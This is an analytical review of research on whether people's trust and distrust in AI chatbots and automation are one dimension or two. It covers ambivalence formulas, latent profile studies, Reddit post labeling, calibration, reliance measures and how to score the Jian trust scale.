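People's trust in a system often differs between tasks. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbot advice on health and relationships, participants clearly distinguished a chatbot's recall of facts from its understanding of emotions. Some considered it an expert on facts, while many doubted that it understood human feelings and behavior. Another example is the person Scharowski and Perrig describe, who trusts ChatGPT to write an email but not to play chess.

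Sun and colleagues give the example of a companion chatbot. Its users may trust the emotional support it provides but distrust its maker's commercial motives.

Shifting between trust and distrust is easy to confuse with holding both at once. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines conversations in which crisis-counseling clients suspected they were talking to an AI. Its coding guide defines ambivalence as "mixed, contradictory, or shifting attitudes" and calls for one label per conversation. A client who rejects AI at first and accepts it later could therefore get the same label as one who is torn throughout.

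Whether someone can trust and distrust a system on one task at one moment depends on how trust and distrust are defined. If both are defined as confident expectations, no one can hold both at once, just as the editor could not be confident both that the reporter would leak the next draft and that he would not.

A passenger may be 99% sure that an automated car will brake and still be afraid, because she could die if it doesn't. If fear is part of distrust, as McKnight and Chervany suggest, she trusts and distrusts the car at once, but if distrust requires confidently expecting harm, she only trusts it. A supporter of the one-dimension view could add that her fear reflects how bad a crash would be, which researchers can measure separately as perceived risk.

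### Attitudes toward a system as a whole

Defenders of coexistence can reply that people also judge systems as a whole. A parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot at home can't give a separate answer for every task. Stapels and Eyssel (2021), in *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, define an attitude as all of a person's evaluations of one object, so hoping that a robot will help with chores and fearing that it will spy on the household are parts of one attitude. Stapels and Eyssel also cite a questionnaire on humanoid robots in which general positive and negative attitudes correlated at .21 across 1,146 people, which means that people with stronger positive attitudes did not tend to have weaker negative ones.

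A single dimension, from distrust to trust, can describe a person's mixed attitudes toward a system. Suppose two users rate their trust in a chatbot on five tasks. One answers 4 every time, and the other answers 7, 7, 4, 1 and 1. Both average 4, but the individual ratings show that the second user trusts the chatbot on some tasks and distrusts it on others. When a questionnaire has no room for every task, separate overall scores for trust and distrust are a quick way to find such people, though they don't show which tasks each person trusts the chatbot with.

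### Cutoffs

The simplest way to count people with mixed attitudes is to choose a cutoff and see how many exceed it on both scores. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. The estimates below are for people who watched the same video in the study by Scharowski and colleagues. They use the averages, spreads and −.46 correlation from that study and assume that the scores are normally distributed:

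| What counts as high | Share of viewers high on both |
|---|---|
| Above the median for that video | 17% |
| Above 4, the middle of the scale | about 3% |
| 5 or more | about 0.1% |

Real scores cluster near the bottom of the scale, so the last two figures are rough. The low figures are also weak evidence about other systems, because none of the four videos gave viewers strong reasons both to trust and to distrust.

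A median split is the worst choice because it counts half the sample as high, even when all the scores are low. If trust and distrust correlated at −.95, about 5% of people would still score above both medians.

### The ambivalence formula

Psychologists call a state of opposed evaluations ambivalence. Stapels and Eyssel measure it with a formula from earlier research, where *P* is the strength of a person's positive evaluation and *N* the strength of the negative one:

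ambivalence = (*P* + *N*) / 2 − |*P* − *N*|

The first part is higher when the evaluations are stronger, and the second part subtracts the difference between them. The table uses trust as *P* and distrust as *N*. The first three people are the respondents whose single scores on the Jian scale were 4.0, 2.0 and 4.0:

| Respondent | Trust | Distrust | Average | Difference | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
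| Newcomer with no opinion | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disappointed user | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| User with strong reasons on both sides | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Enthusiast | 7.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Enthusiast with some suspicions | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Person who answers 4 throughout | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Unlike the single score, the formula separates the newcomer from the user with mixed experience. But it has trouble with the last two rows. Because it equals the lower rating minus half the difference, it gives the enthusiast with suspicions a lower value than someone who answers 3 throughout. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) mentions a simpler alternative, the lower of the two ratings, which would give the enthusiast with suspicions a 4.

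The simpler measure has the same problem with the person who answers 4 throughout. If that person takes 1 to mean the opposite of the statement, a 4 is neutral, but both measures score it as conflict. They work properly only if respondents take the lowest rating to mean "none".

### Feeling torn

Researchers can also ask people directly whether they feel torn. Stapels and Eyssel used three questions, about conflicting thoughts and feelings, indecision, and mixed feelings. They asked 45 people, mostly students, about robots and about staplers, which they chose as something people feel neutral about. All the ratings in the table ran from 1 to 9, and the second row applies the formula to separate positive and negative ratings:

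| Measure | Robots | Staplers |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating from negative to positive | 5.89 | 5.80 |
| Ambivalence formula | 4.31 | 2.34 |
| Feeling torn | 5.70 | 2.99 |

The single rating hid a large difference, which is good evidence that people who give a middling overall rating can have mixed feelings. But the questions were about robots in general, not about trusting one robot with one task.

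A second experiment shows more clearly where such feelings come from. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) had 163 students read about a home robot and list good and bad things about living with it. Of the 827 entries, 241 were about assistance and 143 were about privacy or data security, the most common worry. The students' hopes and fears were thus largely about different things.

Students who read about a more autonomous robot felt slightly more torn (4.27 against 3.96 on a scale from 1 to 7), but their lists of good and bad points were no more ambivalent. The difference in feeling torn was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how comfortable students were with technology. Stapels and Eyssel explain that opposed evaluations make people feel conflicted only when both are active and relevant. For example, a user who knows that a chatbot invents references may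 feel no conflict when it drafts a birthday message.

They concluded that the students were highly ambivalent because the averages were above the lowest third of each scale, which is a low threshold. For the formula, which they applied to the number of good and bad points, the cutoff was 0, so a student who listed one of each would score 1 and pass. For feeling torn, they set the cutoff at 2.3, although the lowest third of a scale from 1 to 7 ends at 3. The average of 4.11 is well above both figures but only about the middle of the scale.

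The odds that a student would refuse to live with the robot rose by 45% with each additional point in how torn they felt. In another study, where students had less at stake, feeling torn did not predict whether they wanted to meet the robot.

### Comparing people who are high on both with people who are low on both

If trust and distrust are one dimension, only the balance between them should affect behavior. A person who rates both at 6 should then act like a person who rates both at 2. Researchers can test this with polynomial regression, which predicts an outcome from trust (*T*), distrust (*D*), their squares and their product:

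outcome = *a* + *bT* + *cD* + *dT*² + *eTD* + *fD*²

When *T* and *D* are equal, the prediction depends only on their shared level, through the sums *b* + *c* and *d* + *e* + *f*. If only the balance matters, both sums are zero.

Moody, Lowry and Galletta (2017), in *It's complicated*, used this kind of analysis for online transactions and concluded that trust and distrust are "most likely separate components". The method suits the question better than factor analysis because it uses the levels of both scores. But if the outcome is another questionnaire rating, respondents' tendency to agree with items can also make the sums differ from zero.

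*Exploring users' post-adoption use of generative AI* (2025) found that ambivalence among 530 users was associated with both extended use and avoidance, through trust and fear. The study treats trust as an effect of ambivalence, not as one side of it, so it doesn't show how many users were high on both trust and distrust.

### Profiles of generative AI users

Latent profile analysis sorts people into groups without a fixed cutoff. It assumes that a sample is a mixture of groups, each with its own typical scores. Software estimates those scores and the probability that each person belongs to each group. Researchers then compare solutions with different numbers of groups.

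Sun and colleagues applied it to the four trust scores of the 1,426 people in their second survey, and chose six profiles:

| Profile | Share | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Full-Spectrum Low-Risk Trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, low perceived risk |
| Moderate Trusters | 24.7% | Middling on everything |
| Uncertain Distrusters | 7.4% | Middling trust in competence, little closeness or belief in good intentions |
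| Rational Trusters | 6.0% | High trust in competence and intentions, little closeness, low perceived risk |
| Full-Spectrum Distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust of every kind, high perceived risk |
| Full-Spectrum High-Risk Trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, high perceived risk |

Perceived risk consists mostly of distrust items from the Jian scale, so the High-Risk Trusters are the group relevant to whether one person can both trust and distrust a system. About 53 of the 1,426 participants belong to this group. Sun and colleagues take them as evidence that high trust and high distrust coexist. They found similar profiles in their first survey, which makes it less likely that the group appeared by chance.

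The High-Risk Trusters could still include people who agree with every statement, because they would also score high on all four factors. Sun and colleagues found that High-Risk Trusters used AI for emotional support more often than Moderate Trusters and were less ready to adopt new technology. A habit of agreeing would not obviously lower their readiness, so this result suggests that some of them had real worries.

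The count may also be too low, because Moderate Trusters may include people with reasons both to trust and to distrust as well as people with no strong opinion, and they outnumber High-Risk Trusters by almost seven to one. The number of profiles is partly a matter of judgment. One standard index kept improving up to eight profiles, the most that Sun and colleagues tried, while another test found no significant gain from adding a seventh (p = .057).

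Sorting people into separate profiles does not show that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes a 2024 study that sorted people into AI enthusiasts, skeptics and the indecisive. It points out that these groups are bound to differ in their attitudes to AI, because the researchers used those attitudes to form the groups.

Even High-Risk Trusters who answered carefully may not have trusted and distrusted AI for the same task, because the questions were about AI in general. A person could agree that AI is reliable because it summarizes articles well and that it is deceptive because it flatters people. The scores don't distinguish this person from someone who both trusts and distrusts AI for a single task.

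### Trust and distrust in single Reddit posts

People writing in their own words choose what to talk about, so their posts avoid some of the problems of rating scales. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* covers about 230,000 posts on generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. Paid annotators labeled a sample of them as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept 2,227 posts on which at least three of five annotators agreed, and then had GPT-5.1 label the whole collection:

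| Label | Annotated posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 812 (36%) | 71,431 (31%) |
| Distrust | 979 (44%) | 60,668 (26%) |
| Both | 67 (3%) | 2,962 (1%) |
| Neither | 369 (17%) | 95,513 (41%) |

The 1% is almost certainly too low. In a test against the annotators' labels, GPT-5.1 found only 15% of the posts that expressed both trust and distrust, and it was right about only half of the posts it labeled "both". If those rates held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 2,962 × .50 / .15, or roughly 9,900 posts (4%). But this estimate is very uncertain because the test included only about 13 posts that expressed both.

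The annotated sample may also understate how common mixed posts are. The researchers chose it to contain 40% trust, 40% distrust and 20% neither, with no set share for posts expressing both. They also dropped posts without a majority label, and posts that mix praise and suspicion are probably more likely to divide annotators.

But some posts labeled "both" don't show one person in conflict. In one example, the writer says ChatGPT usually gives coherent answers but can make mistakes when it lacks context, which is a single sensible judgment about when to trust it. The annotation guide also groups AI systems with the companies behind them, so a post that praises ChatGPT and attacks OpenAI could be labeled "both".

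The researchers say that trust and distrust "coexist in GenAI discourse", since each accounts for a large share of posts. This describes the discussion as a whole. It would be true even if half the writers trusted AI completely and the other half distrusted it completely.

Mixed attitudes may be more common than the small number of mixed posts suggests. Someone who posts about an error has little reason to mention what the chatbot got right, and may praise it the next day. Researchers could follow the same writers across posts to see how many express both trust and distrust over time. To learn whether those writers hold both attitudes at once, researchers would still have to ask them about a single task, just before they use the system for it.

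## What changes for research on calibrated trust

Researchers who study calibration want people to trust a system as much as it deserves. If trust and distrust are one dimension, people only need the right amount of trust. If they are two, people also need the right amount of distrust, and researchers have to say what that amount is.

### Calibration on one dimension

Lee and See plot a person's trust against what the automation can do. Where the two match, trust is calibrated. Overtrust leads people to misuse a system, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", leads them to reject one that would help. As an example of overtrust, they describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust led some paper mill operators to reject automatic controllers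 and lose the benefits of using them.

Lee and See also define resolution, which is how finely trust follows capability. Suppose one alarm catches 50% of faults and another catches 90%, but an operator expects the first to catch 68% and the second 72%. The operator overtrusts the worse alarm and undertrusts the better one. The operator's trust also has poor resolution, because a 40-point difference in capability produces only a 4-point difference in trust.

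Trust can also be more or less specific. Lee and See describe functional specificity, which is separate trust in each function of a system, and temporal specificity, in which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A driver with temporally specific trust might trust automatic steering less in heavy snow and more again once the road is clear.

Trust with low specificity can look well calibrated. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of summaries right but only 35% of scientific references, and a user expects it to get 65% of both right. The user is correct on average, but undertrusts the summaries and overtrusts the references by 30 points each. Researchers who treat trust and distrust as one dimension can still ask users to rate each function separately, and ask again when conditions change.

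### Warranted trust and warranted distrust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust and distrust in relation to a "contract", something specific that people expect an AI to do, such as diagnosing scans correctly or not discriminating by race. A person trusts the AI with a contract if she thinks it can keep the contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. She distrusts it if she thinks it cannot keep the contract and so does not accept that vulnerability. If she has no belief either way, she neither trusts nor distrusts it.

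On their definition, trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, and distrust is warranted if the AI's inability to keep the contract causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool only because its screens look professional. Her trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent, because she would trust it just as much if it got worse. Warrant therefore depends on what causes an attitude, while calibration depends on whether its level matches the system. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust is not always warranted. Scharowski and colleagues use "warranted" more loosely, for any trust in a trustworthy AI.

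Supporters of the two-dimension view often cite these definitions. But as with the definitions by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, a person can hold both trust and distrust only toward different contracts.

It is also unclear what a distrust score should match. If untrustworthiness is only a lack of trustworthiness, the right amount of distrust follows from the right amount of trust, and a second score has no target of its own. It has one only if the system has two properties that can vary separately. Four invented chatbots, each asked 100 questions, show how this could happen:

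| Chatbot | Correct answers | "I don't know" | False answers | What it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | High trust, low distrust |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 | Moderate trust, high distrust |
| C | 10 | 90 | 0 | Low trust, low distrust |
| D | 10 | 0 | 90 | Low trust, very high distrust |

Here trust should match the number of correct answers, and distrust should match the number of false ones. Chatbots C and D deserve equally little trust but very different amounts of distrust. The two numbers can vary separately only because a chatbot can decline to answer. If it always answered, they would add up to 100, and either could be worked out from the other. A supporter of the one-dimension view could reply that the table describes two contracts, answering questions and not making things up, and that people could rate their trust in the chatbot on each.

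People may also have good reason to distrust a system that works perfectly. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a program that estimates a person's risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified the program, but a health insurer uses it to raise premiums. A customer may reasonably distrust the program because the insurer profits when it overestimates the risk. In this case the right amount of distrust depends on who uses the system and for what, and an accuracy test cannot measure either.

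Even with a clear target, a rating on the Jian scale alone cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, because no rule converts 80% accuracy into a trust score of 5 or 6. Researchers can only see whether scores change when the system does. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the AI better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it is warranted. Researchers could do the same with distrust.

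The video study by Scharowski and colleagues comes close to this test. Whether the AI worked affected both scores about equally. But Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust exists only where people face a risk, so asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task does not measure trust. Viewers rated the risk in the accurate chatbot's video at 8 out of 100, so their answers may show how accurate they thought the chatbot was rather than how much they trusted it.

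Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, gave people more at stake by offering the best performers a bonus. In four experiments with 131 people in total, participants sorted geometric shapes, or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice became much less accurate during one phase, and Peters and Scharlau expected trust to fall and distrust to rise. Instead, trust rose and distrust fell following the decline. Some of this may be a response to the advice improving again after that phase. Still, the two ratings moved in opposite directions, as they would if trust and distrust were one dimension, and the distrust rating did not help detect the decline in accuracy.

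### What a single score hides

For people whose trust and distrust scores are equal, the single score on the Jian scale is 3.33 plus a sixth of either score. Everyone from a person who scores 1 on both to a person who scores 7 on both therefore ends up between 3.5 and 4.5. The last two columns below are predictions from the two-dimension view and not findings:

| Trust | Distrust | Single score | Predicted use | Predicted checking |
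|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.67 | Tries the system now and then, with no settled habit | Checks when an answer happens to look odd |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | Uses it for some things | Checks some answers, if the 4s reflect real reasons on both sides |
| 6 | 6 | 4.33 | Uses it often | Regularly checks the kinds of answer that have been wrong before |

The one-dimension view predicts that these three people will behave almost alike, because only the balance between trust and distrust matters.

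Peters and Scharlau also argue that some people trust an AI highly because they understand what it can and cannot do, and others because they have never thought about its limits. A trust score cannot separate the two groups, but Peters and Scharlau suggest that a distrust score might, since wariness and vigilance are typical of distrust. However, the vigilant council employees Saunders and colleagues interviewed did not distrust their managers. Similarly, a user who knows exactly where a chatbot fails may check its references without being suspicious of it, and her low distrust score would make her look uninformed.

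Trust alone may not predict checking at all. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. Their agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" correlated at only .01 with their agreement that they double-check information before acting on it. When Pyae left out five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating items, the correlation became −.12, which was still not significant. A few people answering this way can easily hide a weak negative relationship. The survey had no question about distrust, so it can't show whether distrust would have predicted checking better.

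An older result also counts against treating trusting people as careless. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a complacency questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53% of its failures and people with low scores caught 19%.

### A chatbot that writes good poems and invents references

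Scharowski and colleagues call high trust combined with high distrust the "most preferable" state for a user. Their example is a person who trusts a chatbot with poems but not with references. But overall scores for trust and distrust do not show which task a person distrusts.

Suppose the chatbot deserves a trust rating of 6 for poems and 2 for references, on a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 7 (strong trust). Each of the five invented users below gives each task a single rating on this scale. Assume that when users are asked whether they trust the chatbot overall, or whether they distrust it, they think of the task that gives them the strongest reason to say yes. Overall trust is then the higher of the two task ratings, and overall distrust is 8 minus the lower one. The last column gives the average difference between a user's task ratings and the deserved ratings.

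| User | Poems | References | Overall trust | Overall distrust | Single score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4.33 | 0 |
| Misinformed | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.33 | 4 |
| Undecided | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 2 |
| Enthusiast | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6.00 | 2 |
| Cynic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.00 | 2 |

The single score hardly separates the undecided user from the well-informed and misinformed users. Two overall scores do, which is an improvement. But the well-informed user, who looks up every reference, has the same two scores as the misinformed user, who writes her own poems and copies invented references into her essays, and only the task ratings show which of them is right.

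The two overall scores are even less useful if people answer general questions by averaging across tasks. The well-informed, misinformed and undecided users would then all score 4 on both trust and distrust, and the second score would add no information.

The misinformed user has high trust and high distrust, but her calibration is the worst in the table, worse even than that of the enthusiast who trusts the chatbot with everything. High trust with high distrust is therefore not preferable in itself. Scharowski and colleagues reach their conclusion because the user they describe trusts and distrusts the system on the right tasks. The best combination also depends on the system. If the chatbot deserved a 6 for references as well, the enthusiast would be perfectly calibrated and the well-informed user would be wrong to distrust its references.

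Asking about each task separately fits how people behave. In Pyae's survey, 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. Paaßen and colleagues also consider trust appropriate for what a system was trained to do and distrust appropriate when it goes beyond that. But researchers must choose the tasks in advance, and may leave out the one on which the system fails. Many users will have no experience with some of the tasks and may answer 4, so each question needs a "no opinion" option. The questionnaire also gets long, since 12 items on each of five tasks make 60 ratings.

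### One score, two scores or three items

Researchers who use the Jian scale have conflicting advice on how to score it. Scharowski and colleagues recommend two separate scores, while McGrath and colleagues use a single one. Scharowski and colleagues also urge researchers to check how well the scale works in their own data, or to share the data if the sample is too small for that.

Reporting separate trust and distrust scores is the safer choice because readers can calculate the average single score from the two averages, but they can't recover the two averages from the single one. If researchers also report both standard deviations and the correlation between the scores, readers can calculate the single score's standard deviation too. This holds whether trust and distrust turn out to be one dimension or two. Researchers who only want to compare systems can still combine the scores.

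The three-item short form by McGrath and colleagues, which leaves out distrust, is harder to judge. They designed it for studies that measure trust repeatedly, where 12 items would interrupt people's work. In two experiments, different groups filled in the full scale and the short form after reading about a virtual assistant that had treated them well or badly:

| What differed | Scale | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Difference |
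|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Full | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| Performance | Short | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.56 |
| Fairness | Full | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.60 |
| Fairness | Short | 2.92 | 5.30 | 2.38 |

The short form separated the good assistant from the bad one at least as well as the full scale did. People still marked the assistant down for unfairness on the short form, even though it omits the distrust items and none of its items mentions honesty or integrity. The larger differences in its scores may come partly from dropping weak items, such as the one about familiarity.

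The short form, together with background variables such as age and general trust in machines, explained 85% and 88% of the variation in intentions to follow the assistant's recommendations, compared with 80% and 76% for the full scale. But the outcome items, such as "I would follow the system's recommendation", are close in meaning to the trust items, and McGrath and colleagues call for studies of actual behavior. Each assistant also showed only one kind of behavior on one task, so the experiments could not reveal what the short form misses when an AI gives people reasons both to trust and to distrust it.

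The short form may be more useful for rating separate tasks than for rating a whole system. Three items on each of five tasks make 15 ratings, instead of 60 with the full form. Adding one question about suspicion to each task would bring the total to 20 and separate people who are suspicious from people who merely lack confidence. The shorter questions may not work equally well when used this way, so researchers would have to test them first.

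The best choice depends on what a study is for:

| Purpose of the study | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Find out which of several systems people prefer | Either way of scoring the full scale |
| Separate newcomers from suspicious users | Separate trust and distrust scores |
| Follow trust during a task | The short form plus a question about suspicion |
| Judge calibration for a system with uneven abilities | A trust rating for each task |

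### Raising trust and lowering distrust

The scoring method also affects which interventions look successful. For example, a disappointed user with a trust score of 2 and a distrust score of 6 has a single score of 2.0. If the company convinces him that it does not sell his conversations and his distrust falls to 1, his single score rises to 4.1. This looks like a large gain in trust, but his trust is still 2 and he has no more reason to use the chatbot than before. Scharowski and Perrig note more generally that if trust and distrust are distinct, removing distrust does not necessarily create trust.

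Scharowski and colleagues suggest that certification labels might mainly raise trust, while low accuracy figures might mainly raise distrust. An experiment could test a similar idea by giving each participant evidence that a chatbot is accurate, a guarantee of privacy, both, or neither. If trust and distrust are separate, the accuracy evidence might mostly raise trust, and the privacy guarantee might mostly lower distrust.

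More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Jacovi and colleagues argue that explanations of an AI's decisions should raise trust in a trustworthy AI and distrust in an untrustworthy one. Explanations can also raise trust for no good reason. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, cite a study in which people trusted an AI's advice more when it came with randomly generated heatmaps.

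Raising distrust is risky too. In the experiments by Peters and Scharlau, participants in half of the conditions were told to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice. They performed worse than those who got neutral instructions, but their trust and distrust ratings were no different. An instruction can therefore change how people use advice without changing the trust or distrust they report, and the result does not show that distrust itself hurt performance. Paaßen and colleagues cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it makes people reject correct information along with false information. Mayo recommends encouraging people to pause and consider whether something is accurate before they accept or reject it.

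Specific warnings may work better than general skepticism. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified samples of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice about one kind of sample. The table shows how often they misclassified that kind:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI help, with a warning about errors | 32% | 15% |
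| AI help, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI help | 4% | 6% |

The warning made little difference in the first phase. It made more in the second, but the warned group still made over twice as many errors as people who had worked without AI. Error rates alone cannot show whether the warning lowered trust or raised distrust. If researchers measured trust and distrust before and after such a warning, they could find out which change, if either, goes with fewer errors.

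### Reliance and checking

Research on calibration now relies less on questionnaires than the debate over trust and distrust suggests. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people follow an AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people do this. A person can also rely heavily on an AI without trusting it. One student in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI terrible at math but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

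In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. This design makes two measures possible. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switch to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. Suppose three users each face ten cases of both kinds:

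| User | Switches to the AI's right answer | Keeps own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Usually notices who is right | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A single dimension from distrust to trust could explain why some users always follow the AI and others never do. It does not explain why the last user does well on both measures, which requires telling good advice from bad. The two measures also allow a fairer test of the claim that high trust with high distrust is preferable. If the claim is right, people who score 6 on both trust and distrust should do better on the two measures taken together than people who score 2 on both. If they do no better, having both attitudes has not helped them use the AI well.

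In the experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, the interventions that helped mostly made people think harder, for example by requiring more effort before they accepted advice or by offering a second opinion. Displays of the AI's uncertainty and several kinds of explanation had no effect. This suggests that getting people to examine individual answers may matter more than changing their overall attitude.

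The two measures do not record whether people check the advice. Someone who reads the evidence and then accepts correct advice gets the same result as someone who accepts it blindly. Peters and colleagues argue that neither trust ratings nor reliance directly show whether people notice errors. To detect noticing, they showed people correct and incorrect classifications of shapes and assessed visual attention by measuring how quickly people processed what they saw. Incorrect classifications reduced people's overall attention, but this did not seem to help them judge the classifications. Simpler records, such as whether a user opens a cited source, may be more useful for now.

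Researchers can test whether a distrust score is worth collecting by predicting reliance or checking from trust alone, then adding distrust and measuring how much more variation the two scores explain. Suppose trust and distrust correlate at −.70, and checking correlates at −.25 with trust and .30 with distrust. Trust alone explains about 6% of the variation in checking, and both scores explain about 9%. A study would need roughly 235 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Many experiments on trust in AI are smaller, so a nonsignificant result from one of them would be weak evidence that distrust adds nothing.

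A very small improvement in predicting behavior when distrust scores are added to trust scores would not show that distrust is a separate attitude. Two imperfect measures of the same attitude predict behavior slightly better than one. Suppose a single attitude correlates at .40 with checking a system's output, and the trust and distrust scores are as reliable as they were among people who watched the same video (.89 and .79). Adding the distrust score would then explain about half a percentage point more of the variation in checking. To show a separate attitude, the improvement should be clearly larger than that, and it should appear in behavior that researchers record after people have answered the questionnaire. For a system with uneven abilities, researchers should also run the analysis separately for each task, because distrust of a chatbot's references gives no reason to check its poems.
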